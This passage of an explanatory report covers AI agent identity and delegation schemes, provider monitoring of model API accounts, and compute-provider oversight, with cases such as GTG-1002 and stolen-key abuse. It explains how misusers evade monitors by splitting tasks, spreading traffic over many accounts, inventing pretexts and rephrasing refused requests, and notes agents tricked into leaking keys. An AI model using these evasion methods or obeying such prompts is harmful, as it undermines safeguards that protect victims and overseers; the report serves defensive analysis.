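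*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes a grant that builds on two widely used protocols. OAuth 2.0 lets a person give an application limited access to an account without handing over the password. The person logs in to the service and approves the request, and the service gives the application a token that works only for what the person approved. OpenID Connect adds a signed statement of who logged in, which lets people sign in to one website with an account from another.

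South and colleagues add credentials for the agent. One token identifies the person, another describes the agent, and a delegation token connects the two and sets out what the agent may do. The consultant's grant might contain the following.

| Part of the grant | Example |
|---|---|
| Principal | The consultant, whose identity an existing login provider has confirmed |
| Agent | The travel agent, identified by its key and its provider |
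| Permitted action | Buy one return flight to Oslo and one hotel stay there |
| Spending limit | $1,200 in total |
| Expiry | 5 p.m. today |

The consultant logs in and approves these terms. When the agent tries to buy a $700 flight, it presents the grant with its signed request. The airline checks that it accepts the grant's issuer, that the named agent made the request, that the grant covers buying a flight, that the price is within the limit, and that it is not yet 5 p.m. If the agent then tried to change the password on the consultant's frequent-flyer account, the airline would refuse because the grant doesn't cover that, even if an attacker had hijacked the agent and written persuasive instructions.

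The $1,200 spending limit is hard to enforce across merchants. If the agent next books a $600 hotel, it will have spent $1,300, but the airline and the hotel will each see only a purchase below the limit. The company that handles the money is best placed to keep a running total. Fortune (2026) describes virtual wallets from Cloudflare that let a user give an agent access to funds and, optionally, set a spending limit and a list of approved merchants. A wallet with a $1,200 limit can stop the hotel payment even if the hotel doesn't use delegation tokens.

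Writing the grant is difficult too, because people express what they want in ordinary language. South and colleagues propose translating such requests into access rules that someone can audit, but "a decent hotel near the client" is harder to translate than "one flight to Oslo". The Foundation for American Innovation's *Human-Anchored Intent-Bound Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), a public comment to a US standards agency, goes further by proposing to tie an agent's permissions to the intent a person declares. It lists preventing prompt injection among the benefits. A narrow grant limits the damage a planted instruction can do, but an attacker could still persuade the agent to pay $500 for a hotel that doesn't exist, because the consultant's grant allows that payment.

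Verification gets more complicated when an agent passes work on. The travel agent might ask a specialised hotel agent to find the room, and should give it less authority than it has itself, for example permission to spend $500 on a hotel before 3 p.m. The hotel would need to verify both the consultant's grant to the travel agent and the travel agent's grant to the hotel agent. Otsuka and colleagues find that OAuth 2.0 handles one such grant well, but that nobody has deployed a standard for checking longer chains. Until someone does, the hotel has to trust the agents' own account of who authorized what.

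### Ezra and her four clients

South and colleagues' grant lets a user show what an agent may do. Websites also want to deal with a user who misbehaves without punishing everyone else who uses the same agent. *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), a post by Cloudflare's product director Bryan Becker, addresses this problem with a proposal called Trusted Agent Delegation. Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity, the company behind the World ID credential, put it forward on 5 November 2026.

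One example is Ezra, a personal assistant who runs errands for four clients. One client disputes a purchase, but the shop can't prove which client authorized it because it dealt only with Ezra. Another client has Ezra try out passwords at a bank. The bank can ban Ezra, but then the other three clients lose access too. Both businesses are willing to deal with Ezra, but they can't tell which client she is acting for.

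The proposal rests on the rule that the relationship between users and websites, and each party's security responsibilities, "must be upheld regardless of intermediation" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*). A user who acts through an agent should be as recognisable and accountable as one who visits directly.

The proposal defines four levels of user identification, and a website would choose one according to the risk. The last column of the table applies each level to the client who guesses passwords.

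| Level | What the website receives | What the bank could do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No identifier for the user | Ban Ezra or tolerate the guessing |
| Session | A code that ties one session's requests to one instance of the agent | End that session |
| Account | A stable code for the user from the agent provider or a third party | Refuse that client on later visits too |
| Unique | A third party's identifier that stays the same everywhere, such as a government ID or World ID | Refuse the client even if they hire a different assistant |

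A news website might require nothing, while a bank might require the unique level before it opens an account. At the lower levels, the bank can act against a client without learning the client's name.

The agent provider must also act against users whom websites report for abuse, much as email companies act on reports of spam. Cloudflare plans to require evidence of such controls before it gives a provider verified status. This gives providers a reason to drop a paying customer who harms others, because otherwise their whole service could lose access to many websites. How well this works will depend on how readily Cloudflare removes a large provider, which nobody has yet seen.

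Cloudflare already offers websites a limited version. A feature in early access shows whether a personal agent made a login or sign-up request, and lets the website block an account by its hashed user ID, a scrambled code that stands for that account. The bank could use it to stop the client who guesses passwords without blocking the others. It is less useful to a shop that lets people buy as guests, since guests have no account to block.

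Both companies have a commercial interest in the proposal. Cloudflare sells the controls that websites would use, and World ID is one of the credentials that would satisfy the unique level. World ID is meant to show that its holder is a unique human, but solving the delegation problem also requires proof that this person asked for this purchase. World ID doesn't provide that proof, because a hijacked agent could present its owner's credential as easily as one following its owner's instructions.

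The proposal is at an early stage. Rijo reports that the coalition behind it has not named its members, and the companies have given no dates for the next steps. The proposal also deals mainly with agents that a provider hosts. Cloudflare's post separately covers agents that run on a person's own computer, such as OpenClaw. These are harder to include because there may be no provider to vouch for the user or receive a complaint. 1Password adds that a cloud platform can use special hardware to confirm that an unmodified program is running, but a personal computer does not do this by default.

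### Pseudonyms as an answer to the privacy objection

Biometric Update raises the concern that the proposal's persistent identifiers would follow a person across the web and let websites combine their data about that person. It also cites a survey by Signicat, an identity company, in which only 15 percent of 4,050 European consumers said they would trust AI to use their digital identity.

Pseudonyms partly answer the objection. The bank can ban a client who guesses passwords without knowing the client's name, as long as it can recognise the client on the next visit. An agent provider could give each website a different code for the same user. The bank and the shop could then each recognise a returning client, but they could not compare codes to find out that they have a client in common. If the client commits a crime, the bank could give its code to the police, who could ask the provider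 for the person's details. The provider would then be the trusted intermediary that Chan and colleagues had in mind.

A website doesn't always need to recognise its users. Cloudflare's post points to MOLE, an emerging protocol meant to limit users' requests without giving each user an identifier. That would suit a news website that only needs to keep its servers from being overloaded.

Pseudonyms protect some visits much better than others. The airline needs the consultant's name for the ticket, and the shop needs a delivery address. Two websites can match customers by those details instead of the codes. The agent provider knows which codes belong to which user and may hold a record of every website the user's agent has visited. The user has to trust the provider to keep that record safe or use a provider that doesn't keep one, which may then have nothing to give the police.

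### What identity checks stopped in a simulation

In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) provide one of the few measurements of how identity checks affect attacks. They simulated eight organisations, each with five agents handling work such as admissions and financial aid. An agent could call on another organisation's agents through a liaison. The security tests used two of the organisations and covered 14 kinds of attack. They started with no defences and added checks one group at a time. For most kinds of attack, they ran 75 trials at each stage, testing five wordings three times on each of five AI models. A panel of AI models judged whether each attack had succeeded.

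In the first kind of attack, an outsider without credentials sent a request. With no defences, the attack failed in only 20 percent of trials, when the agent's model happened to refuse the request. Once the software required a key, the attack failed every time. The results were very different for attackers who had credentials or worked through an agent that had them.

| Attack | Stopped with no defences | Stopped with the identity check | Stopped with all four blocking checks |
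|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider without credentials | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| Compromised agent | 44% | 61% | 67% |
| Malicious insider | 96% | 87% | 81% |
| Prompt injection | 51% | 53% | 52% |

The 100 percent follows from the design. The software rejects any request without a key before a model reads it, so no wording could get an uncredentialed attacker through. The result confirms that the check works as intended, but is little evidence about attackers who sign their requests. The check is not designed to stop them, and anyone on the open web can create a key.

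The other rows support this. Nguyen and Husain treat changes of 10 to 25 points as noise when no check targeted the attack, so neither the rise for compromised agents nor the fall for insiders is evidence that identity helped or did harm. The insider attack failed so often at the start because most models refused an obviously harmful request.

Other checks stopped some attacks that the identity check missed. When an attacker secretly replaced an agent's model, the identity check did not detect the change because the agent's key stayed the same. Comparing the running model with the approved one raised the share of these attacks stopped from 0 to 100 percent. Outside the simulation, though, the comparison would rely on a report from the computer that runs the agent, and an attacker who controls that computer can falsify the report. A rule against letting one organisation's request alter another's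 records raised the share stopped from 16 to 71 percent. This rule resembles the airline's refusal of an action that the consultant's grant doesn't cover.

The checks barely affected legitimate work, with agents completing 91 percent of ordinary tasks without them and 92 percent with them. But the experiment included only six such tasks, with 15 trials each, so a check that wrongly stops one request in a thousand could easily have gone unnoticed.

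The simulation also had a single program that monitored every call between the organisations, so Nguyen and Husain did not need delegation tokens to tell where a request had started. Websites have no such program to track the consultant's agent from the airline to the hotel, which is why South and colleagues want the agent to carry the grant with it.

### Stolen keys and cheap new identities

An attacker who steals an agent provider's private key can sign requests that no website can tell from the provider's own. The one-minute expiry doesn't help, because it limits only the reuse of old signatures and the thief can make new ones. The provider has to create a new key pair and remove the old public key from its website. Even then, any website using a saved copy of the old key will accept the thief's requests until it checks for an update.

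Nguyen and Husain tested an attack that they call a stolen certificate, in which the attacker had a certificate from an authority that the organisations did not recognise. They did not test a thief who had both a valid certificate and its private key, and they left out key replacement.

A stolen API key does more damage when agents share it. If a business runs fifty agents on one key and a thief copies it, the business cannot tell from the key which agent made a request, and it has to disconnect all fifty to stop the thief. Giving each agent its own short-lived credentials reduces the problem. Otsuka and colleagues judge that the most mature option is a system that checks a running program and then issues it a temporary identity.

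Delegation tokens need similar care because an ordinary OAuth token often works for whoever holds it. If the consultant's grant names the agent's key, a thief needs both the key and the token. The thief also has to act before 5 p.m. and can spend only what remains of the $1,200.

An attacker may not bother to steal a key, because a computer can generate a new key pair for free in a fraction of a second, and a domain to publish it on costs a few dollars. If an airline blocks one key, the attacker can return with another. Agents are just as easy to copy. Otsuka and colleagues point out that many instances of the same agent can run at once, and that only a link to particular hardware can establish that an instance is unique.

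Websites can give little trust to identities without a history. A shop might let an unfamiliar agent buy one cheap item but not fifty phones. Trusted Agent Delegation uses reputation in this way, so that websites can trust known customers and notice users who keep changing identity to avoid building up a record. This also restricts honest newcomers, because their agents at first look just like those of an attacker using a new identity.

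The unique level makes it harder to start again with a new credential, because each person should be able to get only one. But people can sell or lend credentials. A website that required World ID would also turn away most of its customers. Tools for Humanity says that World ID has more than 40 million users, nearly 20 million of them verified in person, while billions of people use the internet.

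### How few agents identify themselves

All these methods work only if agents use them. Arkose Labs, which sells protection against bots and fraud, says that personal agents identify themselves less than 3 percent of the time. Arkose has an interest in a low figure, because websites need its products most when agents don't identify themselves. The figure must also depend on how Arkose recognises agents that hide, which is difficult to do accurately. The true share could be several times higher, but it would still be small.

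If the figure is roughly right, a website can infer almost nothing from a missing signature, because fewer than 30 of every 1,000 visits by personal agents would come with any identification. A website that rejected the rest would stop the malicious agents among them, but it would also turn away nearly all the honest ones. For now, signatures are more useful for letting in known agents than for keeping out malicious ones.

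Agents have little incentive to change this on their own. Some websites block all the agents they recognise, so an honest agent may get further by passing for an ordinary browser. Becker argues that well-behaved agents need more access to websites, because otherwise people will choose agents that ignore the rules. Providers will probably sign requests widely only when it benefits their customers, such as through a faster checkout or fewer tests to prove that they are human.

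### Standards at the IETF and NIST

The IETF has finished the general method for signing requests, but Web Bot Auth itself is still under development. Cloudflare said in November 2026 that it would keep refining the Web Bot Auth and MOLE drafts and deploy them widely as they mature. The Trusted Agent Delegation coalition plans to examine existing protocols before bringing well-defined problems to the IETF.

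A separate IETF group, WIMSE, works on identities for running programs. In an April 2026 review of the field, Otsuka and colleagues rated this work as ready for use but noted that it establishes only which program is calling, not what the program may do. They also examined AIMS, a draft that individuals had submitted to the group, which combines existing standards into a design for agents. The draft's sections on security were still unwritten.

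In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is less far along. Its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on agent identity and authorization, which the Foundation for American Innovation was responding to. The paper sets out five areas of work but does not explain how to build a system. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation started a broader initiative on agent standards in February 2026.

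The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, has proposed ways to record that an agent is acting on someone's behalf. They rely on the person's approval, typically requested on a phone. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that this can work when agents act faster than people can answer. The consultant might approve one flight, but would soon start approving requests unread if the agent asked about every page it opened.

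Companies already sell products for issuing and checking agent identities. Otsuka and colleagues found that these products use incompatible credentials, recognise different authorities and define delegation differently. The hotel may therefore be unable to interpret or accept a grant from the consultant's provider, even if both have bought agent identity systems.

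## Monitoring accounts on model APIs

Even when an agent hides its identity from a website, the model provider receives the agent's instructions and knows which account sent them. But the provider receives far too many requests for its staff to read, so software has to choose the few that people examine.

### From a request to a decision

Providers keep the details of their monitoring secret, since attackers would use them to avoid detection. But Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) makes the main stages fairly clear. It covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

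Monitoring starts with a classifier, a program that scores each request for signs of a particular harm, such as a cyberattack or work on a biological weapon. The provider can immediately block a request with a very high score, and flag a more doubtful one but let it through. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to study mutations that help the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, spread and evade the immune system.

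The provider then combines the account's flags into a risk score, which can also take into account the account's age, the country of connection, the payment method and any sudden jump in use. The provider also looks for links to other accounts, such as a shared payment card, because one customer may be using many accounts.

Staff review the most suspicious accounts. In the chikungunya case, they noticed that the application presented the researchers as civilians although a military institute would do the work. They traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude, Anthropic's model, from countries where Anthropic does not offer it.

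Finally, the provider decides whether to dismiss the alarm, ask the customer to verify their identity, restrict the account or close it. Anthropic bans accounts that fail this check. The provider may also warn victims, other AI companies or the authorities.

### Why single requests often look harmless

Models refuse many obviously malicious requests. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian malware developer, according to Anthropic. The company's safeguards did less well when the developer split the work into small pieces that looked like ordinary web development.

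In other cases, no individual request was openly malicious. A Russian procurement manager evading European trade controls asked for help with price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers. A Chinese studio used Claude to impersonate people on dating apps, and its instructions read like those of an ordinary role-play service. The conversations did not reveal that the apps charged users for messages and advertised every match as human.

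Honest agents also split tasks, so splitting alone is not suspicious. An agent testing its owner's website for weaknesses and an agent breaking into someone else's may both send the model hundreds of small technical questions. Their requests may differ only in a few words about who owns the website, which the attacker can invent. A provider therefore has to combine weak evidence from many requests.

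### Adding up the flags

Suppose a classifier flags 1 percent of requests from honest customers and 10 percent of requests from malicious ones, and there is one malicious account for every 10,000 honest ones. The odds that an account is malicious then start at 1 to 10,000. I invented these figures to illustrate how the evidence accumulates.

A flag is ten times as likely from a malicious customer as from an honest one (0.10 ÷ 0.01), so each flag multiplies the odds by 10. An unflagged request is slightly more likely from an honest customer, so it multiplies the odds by 0.90 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.909. If the requests are independent, the provider can multiply all of these together:

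Final odds = starting odds × 10^(flagged requests) × 0.909^(unflagged requests)

An account with one flag in five requests gets a multiplier of 10 × 0.909⁴, or about 7. An account with 10 flags in 100 requests gets 10¹⁰ × 0.909⁹⁰, or about 1.9 million.

| Account's record | Odds multiplied by | Final odds of malice | Probability of malice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 flag in 5 requests | 6.8 | 1 to 1,460 | 0.07% |
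| 1 flag in 100 requests | 0.0008 | 1 to 12.5 million | Almost zero |
| 5 flags in 100 requests | 12 | 1 to 860 | 0.1% |
| 8 flags in 100 requests | 15,600 | 1.6 to 1 | 61% |
| 10 flags in 100 requests | 1.9 million | 188 to 1 | 99.5% |

Closing every account with one flag after five requests would be a bad policy, because more than 99.9 percent of those accounts would belong to honest customers. Closing an account with 10 flags after 100 requests looks safe. Among accounts with 100 requests, each additional flag multiplies the odds that the account is malicious by 11, so three more flags are enough to move an account from very probably honest to probably malicious.

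A malicious customer can exploit this by spreading requests across accounts. Suppose the customer sends the same 100 requests from 20 accounts, five from each, and the ten flags fall on ten different accounts. Each flagged account then has odds of 1 to 1,460 of being malicious, and the other ten look slightly less suspicious than average. No reviewer would open any of them. If the provider discovers that one customer controls all 20 accounts, it can pool the requests, and the odds return to 188 to 1.

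The links between accounts must be correct, though. If the 20 accounts merely share a VPN address, pooling them groups unrelated customers together, and a few flags on one customer could count against all the others.

#### Where the arithmetic fails

The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that the flags are independent. If an agent sends the same harmless question ten times and the classifier misreads it each time, the ten flags provide little more evidence than one. The odds would then be at most about 1 to 1,000, rather than 188 to 1.

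Flag rates also vary among honest customers. A professional who tests companies' defences may trigger the cyberattack classifier in 10 percent of requests, as often as an attacker does. For that customer, the flags provide no evidence either way, so the provider needs other evidence, such as proof of employment. Anthropic's toxin cases show the same problem in biology. Its classifier let two researchers redesign venoms and toxins largely unimpeded, because the same work can lead to painkillers or poisons. The company concluded that a classifier can't identify intent in such fields and that only verified users should get the strongest biological capabilities.

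Careful attackers can also reduce their flag rate. If splitting up the work lowers it from 10 percent to 2 percent, the provider needs about 2,350 typical requests, rather than about 64, to bring the odds to even. An agent that sends two requests a second would reach that number in about 20 minutes, while a patient person typing questions might never reach it.

### How Anthropic detected GTG-1002

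The espionage campaign that Chocron and colleagues cite, which targeted about thirty organisations, was such a case. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002.

The group's operators chose the targets. Their software then divided each attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The operators also claimed to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, and that people stepped in mainly to approve major steps, such as moving from scanning to breaking in.

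The false story kept the campaign going for a while, until its sustained activity triggered detection in mid-September 2025. At the campaign's peak, the group sent thousands of requests, at several operations a second. Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the campaign, banning accounts as it found them and notifying affected organisations where it thought appropriate. It confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

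Anthropic didn't publish the number of accounts it closed or the date the campaign began, so the delay before detection is unknown. The ten days are the length of the investigation. Monitoring limited the campaign but didn't prevent it, since some intrusions succeeded. Speed has probably become a weaker clue since then, because many honest businesses now run agents around the clock.

### Thousands of fraudulent accounts

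GTG-1002 drew attention because of how much it did. Other customers hide a large volume of work by spreading it over thousands of accounts. The best documented examples involve distillation, training one model on another's answers. AI developers routinely distil their own models, but Anthropic forbids competitors to copy Claude this way. The networks of accounts used for this copying also serve other customers, including some who run malicious agents, though the copying itself is not an attack by an agent.

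In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach.

The developers bought access from proxy services, which resell Claude without permission. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it.

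In Anthropic's example of a typical prompt, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. One such prompt would seem harmless, but the company became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. The accounts attributed to DeepSeek also shared payment methods and sent matching traffic at coordinated times. Anthropic attributed the accounts by comparing IP addresses and request metadata, and in some cases other companies had seen the same customers.

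Anthropic's September report describes the same practice on a larger scale, attributing over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, more than nine times the February total for all three developers. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. Some of the growth may reflect better detection, but the February bans did not end the practice.

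In its later activity, Moonshot allegedly passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 accounts over ten days. That averages fewer than six requests per account per day, close to the account with five requests in the example above. Scoring each account's risk separately would therefore reveal almost nothing, so Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a network and act against all its accounts together.

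These are Anthropic's allegations, and the three developers it named in February had not responded publicly when TechInformed reported on them. Anthropic also used the February post to argue for export controls on chips, which would hold back the same competitors. Its rival OpenAI gave the allegations some support by telling a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had circumvented OpenAI's access restrictions, as Just Security reports. But OpenAI has the same commercial interest as Anthropic.

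### What the companies report

Anthropic's September report describes dozens of operations, most of them unrelated to copying models. The table adds some of these operations to the cases above.

| Operation | What led to it | Timing | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 espionage | Sustained activity | Ten-day investigation; start not published | Not published |
| MiniMax copying | Patterns across accounts | Found while still running | Part of about 24,000 |
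| Chikungunya research platform | Classifier blocked a request | Banned in May 2026; operator back within days | Not published |
| Russian drone-swarm software | Internal investigation | Began in mid-May 2026; closed by August | Nine |
| Fabricated news in Bangladesh | Internal investigation | Not published | 29, all used by one person |
| Iranian surveillance units | Not published | Not published | 16 |
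| Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic | Tip from outside investigators | Not published | One |
| Fake grassroots posts in Kenya | Tip from OpenAI | Not published | One |

The drone case is a good argument for linking accounts. Eight of the nine accounts were used only for ordinary freelance work, so reviewing their contents would never have exposed the weapons project. The case also raises the awkward question of whether someone should lose an account they used honestly because they share a team with a malicious customer.

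The tips are important because a provider can't see what happens to text after it leaves the service. In the Central African case, outside investigators' work on a radio station led Anthropic to the account used to write the station's scripts. In the Kenyan case, OpenAI noticed a banned customer returning to its service and told Anthropic.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's reports don't give enough information to calculate how often monitoring works. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity over the year to March 2026, but nobody knows how many similar accounts Anthropic missed. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, but the number it missed is also unknown. Both companies are reporting on their own work, and outsiders cannot inspect the logs. The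 companies choose which cases to publish, and they rarely give both the date an operation began and the date they stopped it. They also don't say how many honest customers they suspended.

Anthropic admits some failures. In one case involving Chinese state surveillance, Claude complied over many sessions and no safeguard stopped it. In another, Claude refused at first, but the user rephrased the request and got a list of ten citizens to be placed under "control".

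### Stolen keys

A thief who uses somebody else's API key avoids the customer check and much of the monitoring. The key is tied to a legitimate customer's name, payment method and history of normal use. Anthropic says a stolen key gives criminals something to sell, computing power at the victim's expense, and cover, because the logs attribute their activity to the victim.

In the example above, suppose the honest owner sent 1,000 requests, 10 of them flagged, before the thief took over the account. If the provider adds up evidence over the account's whole life, the thief can send about 500 requests before they cancel out the owner's good record. A provider therefore needs to score recent activity separately and look for changes in how a customer behaves.

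METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, lost a key this way in March 2026 (METR, 2026). One of its researchers ran agents on a rented machine behind a login page. The page failed without warning, leaving the machine open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the machine and got an agent on it to reveal its key. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits on publicly available models. That is nearly $29,000 a day, enough to run about 380 of the very active agents whose costs Bollinger and colleagues estimated.

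METR gives three reasons for not noticing the extra use. Its evaluations normally use huge numbers of tokens and produce many odd error messages, so staff were used to both. Its internal dashboard did not show everyone when requests were hitting the rate limit. The AI company had also given METR the credits for free, so METR received no bill, and neither side could set a spending limit on that type of key. METR eventually worked out that the extra use did not belong to any evaluation, found the compromised machine and alerted the AI company. It has since added spending alerts where possible and now monitors for unusual use of its keys.

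Heavy use is much easier to recognise on a small account. Maruccia reports in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* that in February 2026 a thief used a Google key stolen from three developers in Mexico to run up about $82,000 in two days. Their usual monthly bill was about $180. The story comes from a post by one of the developers, who said that Google had not offered to reduce the bill. If it is accurate, nothing stopped the account's spending from rising about 455-fold. A firm spending limit would have prevented most of the loss without anyone having to judge whether the requests were malicious.

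Stolen API keys and logins supply an established market of unauthorized resellers. *AI Token Jacking*, a post by Smith for a security vendor, relays a finding by Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, that stolen keys reach such resellers within minutes. In one case, the charges came to nearly $1 million. Thieves collect keys that customers accidentally leave in mobile apps, public code and websites. Some also set up fake discount services. According to Anthropic, one group advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly passed its customers' requests to a different model and stole their real Anthropic logins to sell to other resellers.

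Attackers also use stolen keys themselves. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against political parties and media entirely on stolen keys, switching between keys so that the traffic blended in with the owners'. Another criminal took keys from an AI company's testing system and used them to attack about thirty AI companies in four days. In each case, the thieves took the keys from Anthropic's customers, and Anthropic says nobody broke into its own systems.

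A provider that detects such activity can stop the thief by withdrawing the stolen key, but this may also cut off a hospital or business that relies on it. The owner then needs a new key and help finding the leak, because the thief may still have access to the machine that stored the first one.

### Monitoring with less reading of conversations

All this monitoring requires providers to process what customers write, including medical questions, legal drafts and company secrets. *Clio* (Tamkin et al., 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to find patterns of use without staff reading individual conversations.

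Clio uses a model to write a short description of each conversation, leaving out personal details. Software groups similar descriptions, and a model then gives each group a title and a summary. Clio discards groups that contain too few users or conversations, and another model checks the summaries for private information. Staff can then browse the groups and see their sizes. In a test on artificial conversations with known topics, Clio identified the right topic about 94 percent of the time.

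Grouping similar conversations can reveal abuse that nobody has built a classifier for. Clio found a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines, although the individual conversations broke no rules. Anthropic also compares Clio's groups with its classifiers' flags. If a group looks harmful but has few flags, the classifiers may be missing abuse. If a harmless group has many flags, as when players of fantasy games describe fights with monsters, the classifiers need correcting.

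Clio complements account monitoring but cannot replace it, because it discards small groups to protect privacy, which also hides a lone attacker with an unusual plan. The privacy protection is also limited, since a model still reads every conversation in the sample and authorized staff can trace a suspicious group back to its accounts during a safety investigation.

### What a provider can no longer look up

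A provider can add up evidence only while it keeps that evidence. By default, OpenAI has stored API inputs and outputs for up to 30 days to check for abuse. Some business customers negotiate zero data retention, under which the provider deletes the text as soon as the model has answered.

Classifiers still work under zero retention, because they can score a request while the model is processing it. The provider could also keep the scores without the text, which would be enough for the arithmetic above. But a reviewer could not read the conversations to find out why an account has 10 flags, and the provider could not search old conversations for a pattern it learned about later.

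The chikungunya platform used a zero-retention service to hide what its researchers were asking. After Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform, the researchers kept reaching Claude through companies that had zero-retention agreements. Anthropic now argues that it can't safely offer its strongest biological capabilities without retaining some data. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic can run such a search only where text has been retained.

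Businesses have good reasons to want their prompts deleted, though. Thieves may target stored prompts, and courts can demand them. A law firm may be unable to use a service that keeps its clients' secrets for a month. Providers could compromise by allowing zero retention only for customers who have passed a thorough check, and by excluding the most dangerous capabilities from it. This would work only if those customers didn't resell their access.

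### Models resold through other clouds

Many customers buy access to a model through a cloud platform instead of from its developer. Amazon sells access to other companies' models through Bedrock, and its documentation has said that the developers can't see customers' prompts or the service's logs. Amazon runs its own automated checks for abuse and knows who the customer is, but the developer knows the most about how people misuse the model.

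Anthropic found that networks of fraudulent accounts exploit this division by spreading their traffic over its own API and other companies' clouds, so that no single ban would disable them. Suppose the malicious customer with 10 flags in 100 requests sends half of the requests through the developer's API and half through a cloud platform. Each company sees five flags in 50 requests, which multiplies the odds of malice by about 1,370 but brings the probability to only 12 percent, too low to justify closing the account. Combining their counts would raise the probability to 99.5 percent, but the companies would have to know that the two accounts belonged to the same customer.

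Unauthorized resellers cause the opposite problem by putting many customers behind one account. One account that Anthropic investigated served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages within days. One of those customers spent about an hour using it to draft a grant application for research on relatives of the smallpox virus. When customers share an account, the ordinary requests of the others make a malicious customer's flagged requests a smaller share of the account's traffic, and the provider can't tell from the account holder's name who wrote a particular message.

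Companies can reduce the loss by exchanging information. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators, such as internet addresses, with cloud providers and other AI developers. A cloud platform could also run the developer's classifiers on its own machines and report only the scores, which would keep customers' text private. The developer would still need a common identifier for each customer to combine those scores with its own, and a customer using stolen cards and false names would avoid providing one.

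## Detecting misuse on rented computers

Unlike a model provider, a company that rents out computers doesn't normally see an agent's instructions, so it has to judge the agent by how much computing power it uses and where its network traffic goes. This applies to ordinary cloud companies and to sandbox providers, which rent out short-lived, isolated machines for agents to run code on.

### What a provider can measure

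Providers already collect a good deal of data for their own purposes. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) lists this data, based on privacy policies and conversations with companies. To bill a customer, a provider must know which machines the customer rented and for how long, and the customer can hardly falsify this. Providers also track power consumption and the traffic between machines to keep the service running. Some providers record how busy each chip and its memory are.

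| Signal | Misuse that may stand out | Honest work that looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| Machines rented, hours and spending | A sudden large rental on a small account | A product launch |
| Requests to start or change machines | An agent starting machines in a loop | Software that adds machines when a website gets busy |
| Processor use and power draw | Cryptocurrency mining | Scientific computing or video rendering |
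| Network destinations and volume | Port scanning, or a connection to a mining service | A scan by a hired security tester |

Cryptocurrency mining, which earns new coins by performing calculations, keeps processors busy around the clock. This stands out on a machine that normally serves a low-traffic website, but not on one rented for heavy computing. Network traffic is often better evidence because many miners send their results to shared services with known addresses.

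Port scanning means trying many network addresses to find out which services answer. A machine that briefly contacts thousands of strangers' computers is easy to notice. The provider may still have to ask the customer why, because security firms also run scans for their clients.

Much serious misuse leaves no such mark. A criminal's agent that orders goods with stolen cards runs on a small machine, calls a model API and opens shops' web pages, just as the consultant's travel agent does. An open-weight model without its safeguards needs the same chips and about the same power as the original. In both cases the difference is in the text, which the cloud company doesn't read.

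### Heim and colleagues' proposal

Heim and colleagues want governments to require compute providers to secure their systems, keep records, verify what large customers are doing and enforce the rules. Banks and airlines already have similar duties. Airlines, for example, keep records of their passengers, verify who they are and refuse to let some of them board.

For record keeping, the provider would store high-level data about each customer's use, so that investigators could later trace a harmful system to whoever ran it. For verification, a customer would declare what it planned to do with a large group of chips. The provider would use an automated classifier to check whether its measurements matched the declaration, and would investigate unclear cases. Enforcement could range from slowing a customer's work to closing the account.

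A provider could also estimate how much computing a customer has done, which Heim and colleagues call compute accounting:

Operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds

Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, suggest warnings when a customer reaches 50 and 80 percent of 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 order on AI. They calculate that 48,000 H100 chips running at 40 percent of their peak speed would perform about that many operations in 60 days. An H100 peaks at about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers.

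Like the proposed threshold for customer checks, this one is far too high to catch an individual agent. Sixteen H100s would take almost 500 years to reach it. Heim and colleagues' examples of enforcement include disabling an AI system that spreads like a computer worm. They concede that a provider could not currently do this without seeing the customer's code or data. Without that access, it could only close the whole account.

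### Telling training from running a model

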